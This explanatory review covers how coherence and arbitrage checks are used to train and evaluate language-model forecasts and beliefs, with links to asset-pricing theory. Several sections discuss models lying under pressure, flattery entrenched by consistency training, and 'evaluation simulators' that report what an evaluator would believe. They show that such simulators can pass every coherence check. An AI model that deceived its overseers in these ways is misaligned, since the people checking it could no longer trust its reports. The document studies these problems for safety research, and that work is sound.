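No one could have picked out the best run from coherence alone. That run got 85.5 percent of the factual questions and 97.5 percent of the combined comparisons right, but its negation profit was 0.006, above the average for the four penalized runs.

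Training can do this even though moving to the nearest coherent forecasts always improves the Brier score, because the penalty is zero for all coherent forecasts, including those far away. For the forecaster that gave R (a serious incident) 0.40 and "D and R" (a deployment and an incident) 0.45, moving both to 1 removes the incoherence, as does moving both to 0.425. But if no incident happens, moving them to 1 raises the total squared error from 0.36 to 2.

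### Adding known answers

Dragonevskiy's next experiment added anchor questions, whose right answers the evaluator knows independently. Training now also penalized the model's squared error on the real-world statements that the bettor could bet on, including negations and paraphrases. Statements about made-up objects had no anchor, since 50 percent was a reasonable answer to them.

Eight of the ten runs now met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. Of the other two, one clearly got worse and one narrowly missed the standard. The ten runs averaged 84.8 percent on factual questions, compared with 83.2 percent for runs trained on facts alone. Their median negation profit was only 0.0015.

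The known answers may not be the only reason the models stayed accurate, because Dragonevskiy also made two other changes. The first weakened the penalty for incoherence, but four further runs at the original strength also stayed accurate on average. The second saved several versions of the model during training and kept the one that did best on held-out questions, which could have helped avoid collapsed versions. This selection also depended partly on known answers.

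To separate the effects of the bettor and the anchor questions, Dragonevskiy trained another set of models with the anchor questions but no bettor:

| Training | Profit from negation pairs (median) | Profit from two formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and anchor questions | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, anchor questions and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

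Anchor questions alone cut the negation profit by more than half compared with training on facts only. This makes sense because a model that learns to give X a probability of 1 and not-X a probability of 0 is also learning to make them add up to 1. But without the bettor, anchor questions did not improve agreement between the two formats at all.

The gains also carried over to some new cases. In a second model, Phi-3.5, the same training halved the profit from two formats and raised factual accuracy from 77.6 to 82.2 percent. When Dragonevskiy tested Phi-3.5 on a wording of negation that it hadn't seen in training, the median profit was 0.005, far below the 0.126 for the version trained on facts alone, though not as low as the near-zero profit on the familiar wording.

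In another test, Dragonevskiy replaced the perfect bettor with a small neural network that had to learn which bets were worth making. The network received four genuine pairs and four decoys at a time, without labels, and learned to put about 75 percent of its stakes on the genuine ones. A model trained against this network was about as coherent as one trained against the perfect bettor. Learning which bets to make matters because nobody can list in advance all the ways a model might contradict itself in ordinary text.

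The method was less reliable on the 7-billion-parameter model, where one of four runs collapsed and got only 51 percent of factual questions right. Four exploratory runs with a weaker penalty for incoherence or a stronger penalty for wrong answers did not collapse. The right balance between the two penalties apparently depends on the model, and a developer needs questions with known answers to tell whether they have found it.

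### Why forced agreement can lower accuracy

Moving a model's answers to the nearest coherent ones, without changing the model, takes less compute than training it. When Dragonevskiy did this with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points on negation pairs but fell by 3.3 points, from about 50 to 47 percent, on pairs that expressed the same statement in different ways.

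The fall in accuracy doesn't contradict the theorem about Brier scores, because accuracy here means the share of answers on the right side of 50 percent. Suppose a statement is true, and the model gives it 0.55 in one wording and 0.35 in another. Only the first answer is right, so accuracy is 50 percent. The nearest coherent answers are both 0.45, so both are wrong. The total squared error still falls from 0.625 to 0.605, because the second answer's error shrinks by more than the first's grows.

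If the original answers had been 0.65 and 0.45, both would have moved to 0.55, and accuracy would have risen to 100 percent. When both answers are on the same side of 0.5, their average is too, so accuracy doesn't change. Forcing the answers to two wordings to agree therefore improves accuracy only if the answer further from 0.5 is usually right when the two fall on opposite sides.

It wasn't for this model, which was guessing on these statements. The loss may have been partly bad luck, because the test had only 206 pairs, including the negation pairs. A loss of 3.3 points means fewer than 14 more divided pairs moved to the wrong side than to the right one.

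### Coherence as a way to find a model's knowledge

The most impressive gains in accuracy come from a method that uses a broader idea of coherence. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) start with a pretrained model, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. They give it a set of claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, without saying which are true. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a coherent set of true-or-false labels for these claims, which they use to train the model.

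ICM gives each possible set of labels this score:

α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability is the sum of the log probabilities that the model assigns to each claim's label, given all the other claims and their labels. The constant α sets how much this sum counts relative to contradictions. Two labels contradict each other if, for example, they mark different answers to the same maths problem as correct.

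Mutual predictability is similar to C. I. Lewis's idea of claims that make each other more probable, and it often does more of the work than logic. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests (cheating on the tests that check a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

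If exactly one claim in each opposing pair is true, there are four logically consistent ways to label the claims. The model most readily labels the claims favouring honesty and correct code as true, since both fit the concept of harmlessness it learned from text.

There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM starts with a few random labels, usually eight. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves. Early in the search, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels.

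A model trained on ICM's labels judged maths solutions with 77.0 percent accuracy, compared with 78.1 percent for one trained on the correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the scores were 90.9 and 92.0 percent. When the task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses, training on ICM's labels gave 68.0 percent accuracy and training on human annotators' labels gave 65.5 percent. Wen and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

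Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why methods like this can work in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the coherence of a set of answers by the probability the model gives to all of them together. They prove that favouring coherent answers gives the best guarantee of accuracy when a learner has some correct labels and many unlabelled questions, provided the probabilities come as close as possible to the process that produces the correct answers. Pretraining gives a good approximation of that process for many subjects. The search for coherent answers therefore adds no knowledge of its own, and its success depends on what the model has already learned.

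This also explains why ICM can succeed where a penalty for arbitrage fails. The penalty treats every coherent set of probabilities as equally good, whereas mutual predictability favours answers that are probable under the pretrained model. ICM fails when the right answers are no more probable under that model than the wrong ones. Wen and colleagues showed this by defining the "better" poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. Logical consistency still matters, because without it ICM nearly always gave every example the same label when judging helpfulness and harmlessness.

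### Doubts about the method

Later work makes ICM's results look less remarkable. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared ICM with much simpler methods. Showing a model a few examples with random labels recovered 53 to 93 percent of the accuracy gained by showing it many correctly labelled ones, apparently because the examples made the task clear. Repeatedly feeding the model its own predictions as examples and removing contradictions recovered 83 to 100 percent.

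They also found a problem with the TruthfulQA result. The consistency rule for that test used the correct labels, since it required two answers to the same question to get the same label if both were true or both were false. A model that recognized one obviously false answer could then label the other false answers to that question correctly without knowing anything about them.

They also could not reproduce the published results on two datasets. On the data about helpful and harmless responses, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before ICM had labelled 256 examples. Someone without the correct labels would not have known when to stop.

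Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested related methods, though not ICM itself, on harder data. In one test, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. In another, the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, but the labels from nearly all the methods matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments as about maths.

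A set of labels can be coherent because it follows a prominent feature of the data other than truth. This is most worrying on questions where humans don't know the answers, because wrong labels would look just as coherent and nobody could tell that they were wrong.

### Training on outcomes

Another approach is to train for accuracy and see whether coherence follows. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, trained the model Qwen3-8B on forecasting questions with known outcomes, producing a forecaster called OpenForecaster-8B. They then ran the consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues, which had played no part in the training. These are some of the average violations by the logarithmic measure:

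| Check | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(D and R) is possible given P(D) and P(R) | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| An event is no more likely than its consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| A paraphrase gets the same answer | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |

Overall, violations fell by 15 percent on this measure but by only 4 percent on the measure that counts standard deviations. Violations on negation rose substantially. A forecaster that gave X a probability of 0.50 and not-X 0.70 would score about 0.043, and one that gave not-X 0.74 instead would score about 0.063. So training on outcomes can reduce contradictions it doesn't target, but developers can't rely on it to remove them all.

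### The case for training on consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, nevertheless argue that developers should train models to be consistent. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can miss faults that show up only when we compare answers. For example, a model may judge an essay differently depending on whether the user claims to like it, though each reply looks reasonable alone. Checking whether two answers agree is also often easier than writing a correct one, so models can do much of the checking.

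One proposal is a function that scores how well a group of answers fits together. With it, a developer can allow only models that satisfy the consistency requirement, add the score to the usual training objective with some weight, or push the model towards the nearest set of answers that satisfies the requirement. Dragonevskiy's penalty takes the second approach.

Andrews makes the proposal more specific by using theorems such as de Finetti's to choose the requirements. A penalty on arbitrage profit covers every contradiction within a set of answers, including those that a penalty on negation errors would miss. A developer can generate the questions automatically, word each one in several ways, and have a second model look for questions that expose more contradictions.

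None of these authors thinks consistency should be the only goal. Andrews recommends using coherence penalties for measurement and to supplement other training. Pres and colleagues warn that a model might avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious to be useful, and that strict consistency could make it worse at tasks where the right answer depends on context. They want developers to also reward helpful and specific answers, or to limit how far the model moves from its original behaviour.

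A consistency requirement doesn't determine which of two conflicting answers should change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that its descriptions of its own behaviour match what it does. If the model says it refuses a certain kind of request but complies, training can make it refuse or make it admit that it complies. Either change removes the inconsistency, but a developer worried about dangerous requests would much prefer the first.

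The same problem arises with flattery. A model that praises an essay when the user claims to like it, and criticizes it otherwise, could become consistent by always praising it. Pres and colleagues cite *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) for evidence that consistency training can increase flattery in models built to study such faults.

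## Whether coherent answers show what a model believes

A forecaster can give coherent answers by reporting its own beliefs or somebody else's. In our example about deployment (D) and a serious incident (R), it could pass the coherence check by answering every question from its own table, from the developer's, or from one it expects the evaluator to like. To find out which table the answers come from, researchers first had to decide what would count as a belief. They have then compared models' answers under different conditions and looked at what happens inside the models.

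### Four standards for belief

To learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely, we can offer them a choice between a dollar if the first happens and a dollar if the second does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this doesn't work with a language model, which cannot receive the dollar and may not want it. But we can inspect a model's internals much more easily than a person's brain. As a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate program, to read from these numbers whether the model treats the sentence as true.

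Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief:

- Accuracy: the probe's readings are mostly right on questions to which the model should know the answer.
- Coherence: the readings roughly obey the laws of probability, also cover combinations of sentences, and stay the same when we reword a sentence without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: the same probe works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
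- Use: the model relies on what the probe has found when it decides what to write.

A model can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it does, the more useful it is to say that it has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model does well enough.

Accuracy is not enough, because we can test it only on settled facts, and many other properties coincide with truth on those. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that were over 80 percent accurate on common facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes were detecting a property that matched truth only in the original kind of sentence.

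We can test coherence even on questions nobody can answer, and finding it gives us a reason to think the model has a single view. If a probe showed that a model was sure seven is larger than two but doubted that two is smaller than or equal to seven, we wouldn't know which belief to attribute to it.

Herrmann and Levinstein consider coherence "too weak" to identify beliefs, because too many things other than beliefs satisfy it. One of their examples is truth in a fictional world described in enough detail to settle every question. Truth in that world obeys all the laws of logic, so a probe that detected it would be perfectly coherent, but it would be mostly wrong about our world if the two were different enough. Another example is whether most Westerners believe a sentence. This property can violate the laws of logic, because most Westerners may have no opinion on a claim and so believe neither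 it nor its negation. On well-known facts, though, it would be hard to distinguish from truth.

The use standard addresses this problem most directly. Researchers can alter the activations that supposedly mark a sentence as true and see whether the model's behaviour changes as it should. If they make a model treat "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should stop recommending an umbrella in the rain. But the right prediction is often unclear, because behaviour also depends on the model's goals. True beliefs are equally useful to a model whether its goal is to inform its users or to deceive them.

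### Consistent answers as evidence of belief

An evaluator who cannot see a model's activations must infer its beliefs from its answers. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use consistency to decide which answers to treat as beliefs. They want to measure lying, and a model lies only if it says something it doesn't believe.

For each of 1,500 examples, The MASK Benchmark first asks for something, such as a press statement, in a situation that gives the model a reason to say something false. It then asks three times, in neutral terms, about the relevant fact, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5 percent in 2020. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, the benchmark adds two indirect questions about the same fact. When the answers conflict, it treats the model as having no belief on the matter. Otherwise it takes the answer as the model's belief, whether or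 not it is true, and counts a lie if what the model said under pressure contradicts that belief.

Ten well-known models of the time lied at rates ranging from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60), so the benchmark separates honesty from accuracy. Some evidence also suggests that it identifies real lies. When the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether it had told the truth, its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6 percent of cases.

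Checking for consistency in this test removes the questions on which a model is guessing, which could otherwise lead to false accusations of lying. But treating the remaining answers as beliefs also requires assuming that the model has no reason to deceive anyone who asks a neutral question. A model that hid some fact from everybody would give the same false answer all five times. The benchmark would record that answer as the model's belief and score the model as honest if it repeated the falsehood under pressure.

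The main honesty score also favours inconsistent models in one respect. It is the share of examples without a lie, and a model cannot lie about something it has no belief about. A model that contradicts itself on a question is counted as having no belief, so it cannot lose points on that question. Ren and colleagues also calculate the rate of lying excluding these cases, which avoids the problem.

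Role-play makes it harder still to infer beliefs from answers, because a model can speak consistently for a character whose beliefs it doesn't share. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five typical people from past eras. For each, they wrote false claims that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through a substance called the aether. They then applied a truth probe to the models to score these claims, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

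Prompting a model to play a character worked every time, in the sense that the model answered questions about its name, era and occupation as the character would. But it did little to change the model's internal representation of truth. The researchers also tried training models on 300 answers written in character, and a longer procedure called Open Character Training, in which the model also learns from its own descriptions of itself as the character. For comparison, they tested models with "emergent misalignment", which behave badly in many areas after training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

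| Training | Rise in the probe's score for false claims | Defends the claims when challenged | Reasons from the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because it concerns different claims. For example, its rise in the probe's score is for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people who committed them.

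After training on in-character answers, a model playing Darwin will say that light travels through the aether, but its activations still represent the claim as false, and it usually backs down when asked if it is sure. Its answers about nineteenth-century physics could still all be coherent. An evaluator would learn more about the model's beliefs by challenging a claim, or by asking a question whose answer depends on that claim, than by checking more answers for coherence. The other two rows suggest that some kinds of training change what a model believes as well as what it says, so it would be wrong to assume that a model never believes what its character says.

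The probe is imperfect evidence of belief. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that it might be tracking how likely a statement is to appear in text, or how well the statement fits with others. After training on in-character answers, probe scores weakly predicted which claims models would defend, with a correlation of 0.21. Models defended about 7 percent of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27 percent of those one standard deviation above.

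### The same claim in two styles

A model can also adopt somebody's point of view without being told to play a role, merely because of how we ask the question. The elicitation context is the wording, language, role and surrounding text of a question. In economics, the law of one price is the rule that identical goods should sell at the same price everywhere. Applied to a model, it requires the same claim to get the same probability in every elicitation context that doesn't change the claim's meaning.

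Dragonevskiy proves that a language model can break this law because it has learned its training text perfectly. Suppose half of the text about our AI system comes from an author who always writes that it will cause an incident, and half from one who always writes that it won't. The first uses a formal style 80 percent of the time and a casual style 20 percent of the time, and the second does the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first author wrote a given formal passage is

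(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The model that best predicts this text therefore gives R a probability of 0.8 in formal contexts and 0.2 in casual ones. Its answers are coherent within each style, since it gives not-R the remaining probability. But a bettor can ask casually and buy a ticket on R for 20 cents, then ask formally and sell one for 80 cents. The bettor keeps 60 cents whether or not R is true, an arbitrage profit of 0.30 per unit staked. An evaluator who asked every question in the same style would never find this inconsistency.

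More data or a larger model would not remove the gap, because the model already predicts the text as well as possible. It could satisfy the law of one price by answering 0.5 in both styles, but it would then be worse at predicting what each author writes. The standard penalty for prediction errors, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what the author wrote, would rise from 0.72 to 1 bit per claim. Training on text prediction alone therefore pushes the model away from consistent answers. Dragonevskiy concludes that developers have to add a training goal that compares answers across contexts.

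The theorem doesn't cover the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training could reduce the gap, but it evidently doesn't always eliminate it, since Dragonevskiy found large differences between question formats in some models that had already been trained this way.

Style is evidence about who wrote a passage, and a good forecaster should use all its evidence, so one might object that the model is reasoning correctly. Dragonevskiy agrees that this is right for predicting the training text but replies that a user asking a question did not write that text. A developer may write casually because it is quicker, or ask in Russian because that is their first language. Neither choice is evidence about whether an incident will happen, so neither should change the model's forecast.

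The reply is convincing when the context is irrelevant, but someone has to decide whether it is. A user who asks why the system failed last night has given the model a good reason to raise its probability of an incident. Dragonevskiy applies the law of one price only to contexts that the model's deployers have declared equivalent. The rule for negation is different, because an evaluator can apply it without knowing anything about the subject. If a model fails a test of the law of one price, the evaluator may have found a contradiction or may have overlooked evidence in the wording.

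A bettor can also guarantee a profit from two sensible people who disagree, by buying from one and selling to the other. So a guaranteed profit across contexts shows that the two answers don't express a single opinion, but not that either answer is irrational. The theorem gives us no reason to choose 0.8, 0.2 or the average as the model's own belief about R, because the model has only ever predicted what other people would write. Agreement across styles wouldn't show what the model believes either, since a model that always imitated the first author would also pass the test.

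### Searching for truth inside the model

A model's answers may reflect whatever it is imitating. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) tries to bypass those answers with contrast-consistent search, a method that trains a probe on the model's activations without telling it which statements are true. The method relies on coherence instead, on the theory that few things inside a model other than truth obey the laws of logic.

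The method turns each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". It records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect which word came last. The probe takes a weighted sum of the adjusted activations and converts it into a probability. Let p₊ be its probability that the "Yes" statement is true and p₋ its probability that the "No" statement is true. Training looks for the weights that minimize the average of this loss over all the questions:

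(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

The first term is a negation check, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. If it were the only term, a probe that always output 0.5 would have zero loss. The second term prevents this by adding 0.25 to the loss when both probabilities are 0.5. The total is zero only if the probe assigns one statement a probability of 1 and the other 0.

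Across ten datasets and five models, the method's probes were right 71.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. Probes trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 percent. When the researchers tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with several wrong answers, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The probe seemed able to find knowledge in the model even when the model's output contradicted it.

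Burns and colleagues recognized that swapping p₊ and p₋ on every question leaves the loss unchanged, so a probe that is always right has the same loss as one that is always wrong. In their tests, they used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy. They suggest that questions joined by "and" could in principle show which interpretation is correct without any known answers.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the gap is much larger. For any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters, a probe can output p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 when the question has the property, and p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1 when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero, which is as low as a probe that detects truth could achieve.

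Their other theorem extends this to probes with an imperfect loss. For any probe and any set of questions, we can reverse the probe's answers by replacing both of its probabilities on each question with 1 minus their original values. The loss stays the same, provided we use a slightly corrected version of it that treats high and low probabilities symmetrically. We can therefore make the probe give any set of answers by choosing which questions to reverse.

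These theorems show that bad probes with a low loss exist, but training might never find them, and a simple weighted sum of activations might be unable to count letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the method finds in practice. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing, and many probes had learned to detect the added word perfectly.

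In a more realistic test, each prompt mentioned whether a character, Alice, thought the review was positive. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice. A third test avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion of the text in question. Its prompts showed Alice sorting texts by topic and deliberately giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, yet on new texts about companies, almost half gave the wrong answers Alice would have given, while remaining accurate on other topics.

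Coherence may not explain the original success of contrast-consistent search. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with a standard statistical method that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which activations vary most. The two methods' answers matched more often than their accuracy alone would explain. Apparently both methods found whatever was most prominent in the activations, which in the original datasets was often the truth.

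A stricter coherence requirement might solve only part of this problem. A probe that detects "Banana" would probably fail if it also had to handle conjunctions and other logical relations between questions, because the words were added at random. Alice's opinions are harder to rule out, because a character can have consistent beliefs, and a model that represents them will represent something that passes any number of consistency checks. Farquhar and colleagues offer this as speculation, since they could test only existing methods.

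Collin Burns suggested in 2022 that a model would contain only a few coherent sets of beliefs, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Sturgeon and colleagues' results partly support Burns. In the models they studied, one direction in the activations separated what a character would believe from what the character would reject. It was almost perpendicular to the direction that separated true from false, so a model can represent a character's beliefs separately from the truth. But the researchers could identify the truth direction only because they had trained the truth probe on statements they knew to be true or false.

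### Answering as the evaluator would

Known answers help distinguish the model's beliefs from Alice's, but they help much less in distinguishing the model's beliefs from the evaluator's. If the evaluator's answers to the known questions are right, "what is true" and "what the evaluator thinks is true" match on all of them.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu made this problem well known in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. If a thief tampers with the camera, the AI may know the diamond is gone while a person watching the video thinks it is still there. We want the AI to tell us, but training may have taught it to say what a person watching the video would believe. They call such a model a "human simulator". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader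 term "evaluation simulator" for a model that says what its evaluator would judge true, since the evaluator needn't be human.

They give the example of a model trained to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the model could learn either to recognize correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. Both strategies would match every label in training. They would give different answers only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is where we would most want the model's opinion.

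Friedl and colleagues turn this into theorems about an agent that answers questions. They call an answer honest if the agent considers it the most likely one, so the agent states a best guess without a probability. For example, our forecaster believes that P(R given D) is 0.533, so if it learns that the developer has deployed the system, its honest answer to whether there will be an incident is yes.

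One of the theorems is encouraging. If the agent's observations are enough to determine the right answer, and the agent is capable enough, then it is honest exactly when it tells the truth. Rewarding true answers would then also reward honest ones. The other two theorems explain why this may still not produce an honest agent:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. "Robustly capable" means that it earns the highest expected reward in every situation considered. Since the reward depends on the evaluator's verdict, an honest agent would lose reward whenever it could see that the evaluator was going to be wrong.
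- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may produce either an honest agent or an evaluation simulator. This holds if the training method is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in the training situations.

All three theorems assume that the agent and its developers describe the world using the same variables, that each question is clearly about the value of one of them, and that the agent is never mistaken about what it directly observes. The encouraging theorem and the one about predictable mistakes also assume that an answer affects nothing except the agent's reward, and that the best way to answer depends on how the world works. Even then, they hold only for "almost all" such environments, so there can be rare exceptions.

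The word "impossibility" in the title overstates the result about a perfect evaluator. That theorem shows that training might produce a simulator, but not how likely this is, and it applies only if nothing in the training method favours honest agents. Real training methods do favour some solutions, such as simpler ones, but nobody knows whether honesty is simpler than simulation for an advanced model. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could also use a model's internals to give feedback on honesty. This would require a probe that reliably finds the model's own beliefs, and contrast-consistent search does not provide one.

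A coherence check might also favour honest agents, even on questions too hard for the evaluator to give useful feedback. People contradict themselves, especially on hard questions, so a model that imitates a person may copy those contradictions, whereas a model that reports one coherent set of beliefs would avoid them.

Suppose a forecaster reports the probability that the evaluator will judge each event to have happened. The evaluator is good at recognizing deployments but overlooks half of the incidents that follow them. The forecaster believes that "D and R" has probability 0.32, so it reports 0.16. Suppose also that the evaluator investigates more carefully when asked whether a deployment went *without* an incident, and never makes a mistake. The forecaster then reports its true belief of 0.28 for "D without R". These two reports add up to 0.44, but the forecaster gives D a probability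 of 0.60. The check exposes this contradiction, which came from the evaluator's habits. A bettor can exploit it by buying a third of a ticket on each of the two smaller events and selling a third of a ticket on D, keeping 0.16 / 3 = 0.053.

Now suppose the evaluator's mistakes are consistent. Whenever it overlooks an incident after a deployment, it also says that the deployment went without one. The simulator's reports then come from the right-hand column of this table:

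| Atom | What the forecaster believes | What the evaluator would judge true |
|---|---|---|
| D and R | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| D without R | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| R without D | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The simulator gives R a probability of 0.24 instead of 0.40, and P(R given D) is 0.267 instead of 0.533. It still passes every coherence check, however many questions the evaluator asks. This happens whenever the evaluator's judgments together always pick out exactly one atom, because the probabilities of the possible verdicts then form a distribution over the atoms, which is all that coherence requires.

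A coherence requirement therefore seems not to help when the simulator is also coherent. This is an inference, since Friedl and colleagues don't discuss coherence requirements and their theorems concern best guesses, not probabilities. But the reasoning behind their last theorem still applies. If the honest forecaster and the simulator both satisfy the requirement and do equally well in training, adding the requirement does not give the honest one an advantage in training.

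Catching an incoherent simulator doesn't ensure that training will make it report its beliefs. Training could remove the contradiction in the first example by making the forecaster report its beliefs or by making it simulate the more consistent evaluator in the table. A penalty on arbitrage profit would be zero in both cases. Honest forecasters also contradict themselves for ordinary reasons, so a contradiction is weak evidence that a model is simulating anyone. The check is least useful when a model simulates a careful evaluator whose opinions are consistent but wrong about something important.

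## What financial theory says about prices and beliefs

A forecaster that reports its own beliefs and one that predicts the evaluator's verdicts can both pass every coherence check. Financial economists have a similar problem with market prices. What someone will pay for a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens depends on how likely they think the event is and on how useful a dollar would be to them if it happened. Someone who thinks the event has a 40 percent chance may therefore be willing to pay only 25 cents. Prices that are consistent with each other look like the market's probabilities for future events, but their consistency doesn't show how much of each price reflects belief and how much reflects the usefulness of the dollar.

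### Prices that leave no free lunch

In finance, an arbitrage is a trade that never costs anything, now or later, and brings in money in at least one outcome. The first fundamental theorem of asset pricing describes the prices that rule this out. Dybvig and Ross (2003) prove it for a finite number of outcomes in *Arbitrage, State Prices and Portfolio Theory*. The theorem uses state prices. An outcome's state price is today's price for a claim that pays $1 if that outcome occurs and nothing otherwise, though nobody has to trade such claims. A set of prices allows no arbitrage exactly when we can give every outcome a positive state price so that multiplying any asset's payoff in each outcome by that outcome's state price, then adding up the results, gives the asset's price.

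One of Dybvig and Ross's examples has three equally likely states, with state prices of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.40. An asset that pays $1 in the first state and $2 in the other two costs 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.80 = $1.50. An asset that pays $2, $2 and $1 costs $1.40. Both assets pay $1 with probability one third and $2 otherwise, but the second costs ten cents less.

Half of the proof is easy. If all the state prices are positive, an asset that sometimes pays something and never loses anything must have a positive price, so it can't be a free lunch. For the other half, Dybvig and Ross use a plane to separate the trades that people can make from the free lunches, and the slope of the plane gives the state prices. They also prove that both conditions are equivalent to a third, that somebody who prefers more money to less could have a best portfolio. If there were a free lunch, such a person could improve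 any portfolio by adding more of it, so no portfolio would be best.

The three state prices in the example add up to 0.90, so a guaranteed dollar in the future costs 90 cents today. Dividing each state price by 0.90 gives 0.333, 0.222 and 0.444. These numbers are positive and add up to 1, so they obey the laws of probability. Economists call them risk-neutral probabilities, because somebody who held them as beliefs and didn't mind risk would think every asset fairly priced. But nobody has to hold them as beliefs. In the example, everyone knows that each atom has a probability of one third.

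De Finetti's theorem is nearly the same result as the fundamental theorem of asset pricing. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, derive both from one theorem about systems of linear inequalities. Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, treats the absence of arbitrage as the principle that unites the branches of rational choice theory. If we read a forecaster's reports as prices, passing a Dutch-book check therefore guarantees that a risk-neutral distribution fits them, but not that this distribution is anyone's opinion.

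### What a dollar is worth in each outcome

People pay more for money that will arrive when they are short of it. A homeowner may pay $1,500 a year to insure against a fire that would cost $500,000 and has a 1 in 500 chance of happening. The homeowner may know that the expected payout is only $1,000 and still buy the policy, because a dollar would be worth much more to them after a fire.

An investor who can buy a claim on each atom will keep buying until the atom's probability, multiplied by the value of one more dollar if that atom occurs, is proportional to its state price. So a state price is proportional to a belief multiplied by a state weight, which is the positive factor by which a price or report inflates or deflates an atom relative to belief. Here the state weight is the value of that extra dollar.

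In *The Recovery Theorem*, Ross (2015) describes how the prices of options on the S&P 500 imply a higher probability of a 25 percent fall within a month than past returns do. Investors may expect more crashes than there have been, or they may be willing to pay a lot for protection against one, and we cannot determine which from option prices alone.

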